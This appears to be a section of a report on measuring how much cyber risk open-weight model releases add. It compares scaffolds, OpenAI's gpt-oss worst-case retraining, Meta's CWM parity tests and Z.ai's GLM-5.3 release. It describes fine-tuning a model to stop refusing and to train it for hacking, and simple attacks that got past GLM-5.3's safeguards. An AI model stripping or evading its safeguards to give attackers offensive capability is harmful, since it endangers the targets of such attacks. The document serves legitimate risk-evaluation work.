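### When a gap in scores overstates the danger

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a new model beats its rival by 25 points in a plain scaffold, but outside developers have already built the rival a better one. The table uses invented scores to show how much the release might then add.

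| Setup | Rival | New model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold for both | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| Better scaffold for the rival only | 45% | 45% | None |
| Better scaffold for both, equal gains | 45% | 70% | 25 points |
| Better scaffold for both, new model gains little | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

The last two rows are better guides than the second to what the release adds. In the second row, the release seems to add nothing because outside work has closed the gap, but the same outsiders can work on the new model as soon as its weights are public. The release adds less than the plain scores suggest only if the new model gains less from such work than the rival does. That could happen if the new model can already do some of what the rival needs a scaffold for, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could with some of the Incalmo toolkit's work.

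The baseline can be far too low. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, better context management doubled MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score, so a developer who had compared a new model with MiMo in the plain scaffold would have set the baseline at about half the score attackers could reach.

### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, though not enough to build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests, and then trained it for hacking with reinforcement learning.

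The training set contained 264 CTF challenges at high-school, university and unclassified levels. The agent worked in a terminal with security tools installed and could browse the web, except sites that contained solutions. The team used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept a separate set of professional-level CTFs for the final test. It also tested the model on five cyber ranges, four rated easy and one medium.

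According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI ran each CTF 16 times and used those runs to estimate the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. On the professional CTFs, the retrained model scored three percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model finished any of the ranges unaided. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded with hints, but the model card reports that none did.

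Other ways of raising the CTF scores added at most four points. The team trained the model on successful runs by another OpenAI model, and it also had gpt-oss propose several next moves at each turn and choose the best. To estimate the effect of many more attempts, it fitted the curve

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt, $k$ is the number of attempts, and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth only ten independent ones. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional CTFs. Wallace and colleagues consider that feasible for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code, but a likely deterrent for one trying to stay hidden on a live system.

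#### Failures of general agentic ability

Wallace and colleagues judged that most of the failures they saw came from weak general agentic ability. The model misunderstood time limits, waited on slow commands, made formatting errors when calling tools, ignored useful hints and abandoned promising approaches too soon. It sometimes gave up and guessed the flag. Web access hardly helped, because the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%.

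The team does not report how often each failure occurred, but its account would explain why extra security training achieved so little. The account also makes the result less convincing as a worst case. If poor agentic habits were limiting the model, training on CTFs was not the most direct way to improve it, and an attacker might gain more from better software.

OpenAI did little to test that possibility. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffold was simple and cite Singer and colleagues' work on Incalmo as evidence that more elaborate ones can help. Outside reviewers had recommended better scaffolding. OpenAI tried one such method on the hacking tests but declined to apply it to every evaluation because it expected little further gain. That expectation was reasonable for the models of the time, since the open-weight models that Singer and colleagues tried could not make use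 of Incalmo.

#### What OpenAI compared it with

For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. It reasoned that o3 was below the "High" danger level in its own safety framework, and that gpt-oss was no better than o3. This does not establish that gpt-oss was only as capable as the open-weight models attackers already had. Even if gpt-oss only matched o3, releasing it could still add risk, because OpenAI can monitor o3's users and close their accounts but cannot do the same to people who run gpt-oss on their own computers. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by six to ten months in hacking, according to AISI, so matching o3 could have put gpt-oss well ahead of its open-weight rivals.

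The range results also say little about relative ability. If every model scores zero, the test cannot show which is closest to succeeding.

OpenAI compared a retrained version of gpt-oss with open-weight rivals in biology. The retrained model was generally the most capable, but only by small margins. OpenAI had not given the rivals the same training or tools. Wallace and colleagues note that this understates the rivals' worst-case capabilities, so gpt-oss's real lead was probably smaller than measured.

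### Meta's assessment of Code World Model

Meta relied more directly on parity in assessing its Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Song, Ney and colleagues (2026) compared CWM with three larger open-weight models and concluded that its release was unlikely to add much danger. The report is dated May 2026, but Meta had already summarised the tests in its technical report *CWM* (2025).

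The agent ran in a plain ReAct loop with only a Bash command line and Python as tools. It had ten attempts at each task, each limited to 15 minutes, and Meta counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Meta chose the time limit because successful runs usually finished much sooner. Meta did not retrain CWM for hacking because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

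| Test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security questions (WMDP) | 63.6% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 61.4% |
| Cybench puzzles solved | 10 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Hack The Box machines taken over | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hack The Box steps completed, average | 41.0% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 41.9% |
| Exploits for compiled programs | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

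Llama 4 Maverick did best on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, but worst on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The model that did worst on WMDP, gpt-oss-120b, did best on Cybench. A developer who compared the two models only on security questions would have wrongly expected Llama 4 Maverick to solve more puzzles, although the difference was only four puzzles.

On the Hack The Box machines, Meta told the agents what kinds of flaw to expect and which steps to take. If an agent failed a step, it received the correct result and went on to the next. The step scores therefore measure skill at individual steps more than the ability to sustain an attack. For the compiled programs, Song and colleagues report that agents struggled with multi-step sequences, guessed when they should have used debugging tools, and could not go beyond well-known techniques.

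CWM did not come first in any row, which supports Meta's conclusion. But the test was too small to establish parity on Cybench. If one model truly solved 25% of such puzzles and another 40%, the standard error of the difference over 40 puzzles would be about ten points, or somewhat less because both models face the same puzzles. The test could therefore easily miss a real 15-point advantage.

Two models can also reach the same total by solving different puzzles. CWM and Qwen3-Coder each solved ten, but CWM solved two of medium difficulty and Qwen3-Coder only one. So in these runs, CWM solved at least one puzzle that Qwen3-Coder did not. An attacker with both models could solve more puzzles than an attacker with only one of them.

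Refusals are another reason to doubt the measured baseline. Song and colleagues saw gpt-oss-120b give general advice on some puzzles instead of attempting them, but Wallace and colleagues reported that it never refused in OpenAI's hacking tests. If Meta's setup kept gpt-oss-120b from performing at its best, the real baseline was higher, and CWM's release added even less risk.

On the other hand, Song and colleagues acknowledge that their tests, which used a plain scaffold, might have missed abilities that better tools, memory and planning would reveal. If CWM would gain more from these than its rivals would, its scores understate the added danger. Meta did not test whether it would, and it left the effect of retraining CWM for hacking to future assessments.

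### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company said it needed about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that day. Axios linked the delay to the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings. The weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 28 August, according to the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*.

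Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, told Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not a fully independent observer.

The delay gave defenders a short head start but could not limit what attackers eventually received. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not control how people changed or used the published weights. After the release, Anthropic's Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the capabilities available to attackers, but also noted its value to defenders. In separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13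 multistage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

A parity claim based on CyberGym would not have reflected most of this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic limit their strongest hacking models to registered organisations, whereas Z.ai restricted the weights only temporarily.

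### What safety frameworks ask developers to measure

Developers use safety frameworks to set the level of danger at which they will restrict a model. OpenAI's "High" level, as Wallace and colleagues applied it in 2025, covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. For gpt-oss, OpenAI put more emphasis than in earlier releases on how the model compared with existing ones, because it could do little to control the weights after release.

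Meta's framework, as applied to CWM, lists two dangerous hacking outcomes: an automated end-to-end attack on a well-protected company network, and automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical unknown flaws in current software. Meta tested skills that either outcome would require, but no test included a full company network with working defences. Meta rated the danger from CWM "moderate".

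Tse and colleagues, from Concordia AI and Z.ai, ask for more elicitation than Meta did. They want developers to estimate the most capability a well-resourced attacker could get from the weights, including by retraining the model. They also call for new tests whenever a model's post-training, tools or agentic abilities change, so an old finding of parity would not automatically apply to a more reliable successor.

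| | OpenAI, gpt-oss | Meta, CWM | Concordia AI and Z.ai framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scaffold | Terminal and browser, with some variations | Bash and Python | New tests when tools change |
| Comparison for hacking | o3 | Three open-weight models | Existing tools and closed models |

The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework could be too lenient because it uses closed models as a baseline. It recommends only light measures for a release that is much less capable than the best closed models. But such a release might still be far more capable than any model attackers can already download, and attackers may only be able to use the closed models with safeguards in place.

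### One standard scaffold or best-effort elicitation

Using a single standard scaffold makes results easier to compare and repeat. Song and colleagues chose a simple one to create a "level playing field" between models. A simple scaffold is also cheap enough to run on many rival models, but it can understate what attackers would achieve, and by different amounts for different models.

Best-effort elicitation comes closer to an upper bound on a model's ability, which matters because developers cannot take back released weights if they have underestimated the model. But it requires money and expertise, the result depends on how hard the evaluators try, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to stop early. Two developers' best efforts are also hard to compare, and Wallace and colleagues said they lacked the capacity to retrain every rival as they had retrained gpt-oss.

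A developer who wants to show parity can use both methods without doing equal work on every model. Let $U_N$ be an upper bound on what attackers could do with the new model, and $L_R$ a lower bound for the rival. Then

$$\Delta \le \max(0,\ U_N - L_R)$$

If a serious effort to improve the new model still leaves it no better than the rival running in a plain scaffold, the release probably adds little. Improving the rival could only strengthen that conclusion. OpenAI's biology comparison roughly followed this design. Meta instead tested CWM and its rivals in the same plain scaffold, which gave a lower bound on each model's ability. Even if those lower bounds are equal, they put no limit on $\Delta$.

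If the new model scores much higher than its rival, the developer has to improve the rival too before it can tell whether the lead is real. Even then, $U_N$ is only an estimate. In its model card, OpenAI describes its hacking scores as probable lower bounds, since better scaffolding might raise them. Outsiders can keep building that scaffolding long after the developer has made its decision.
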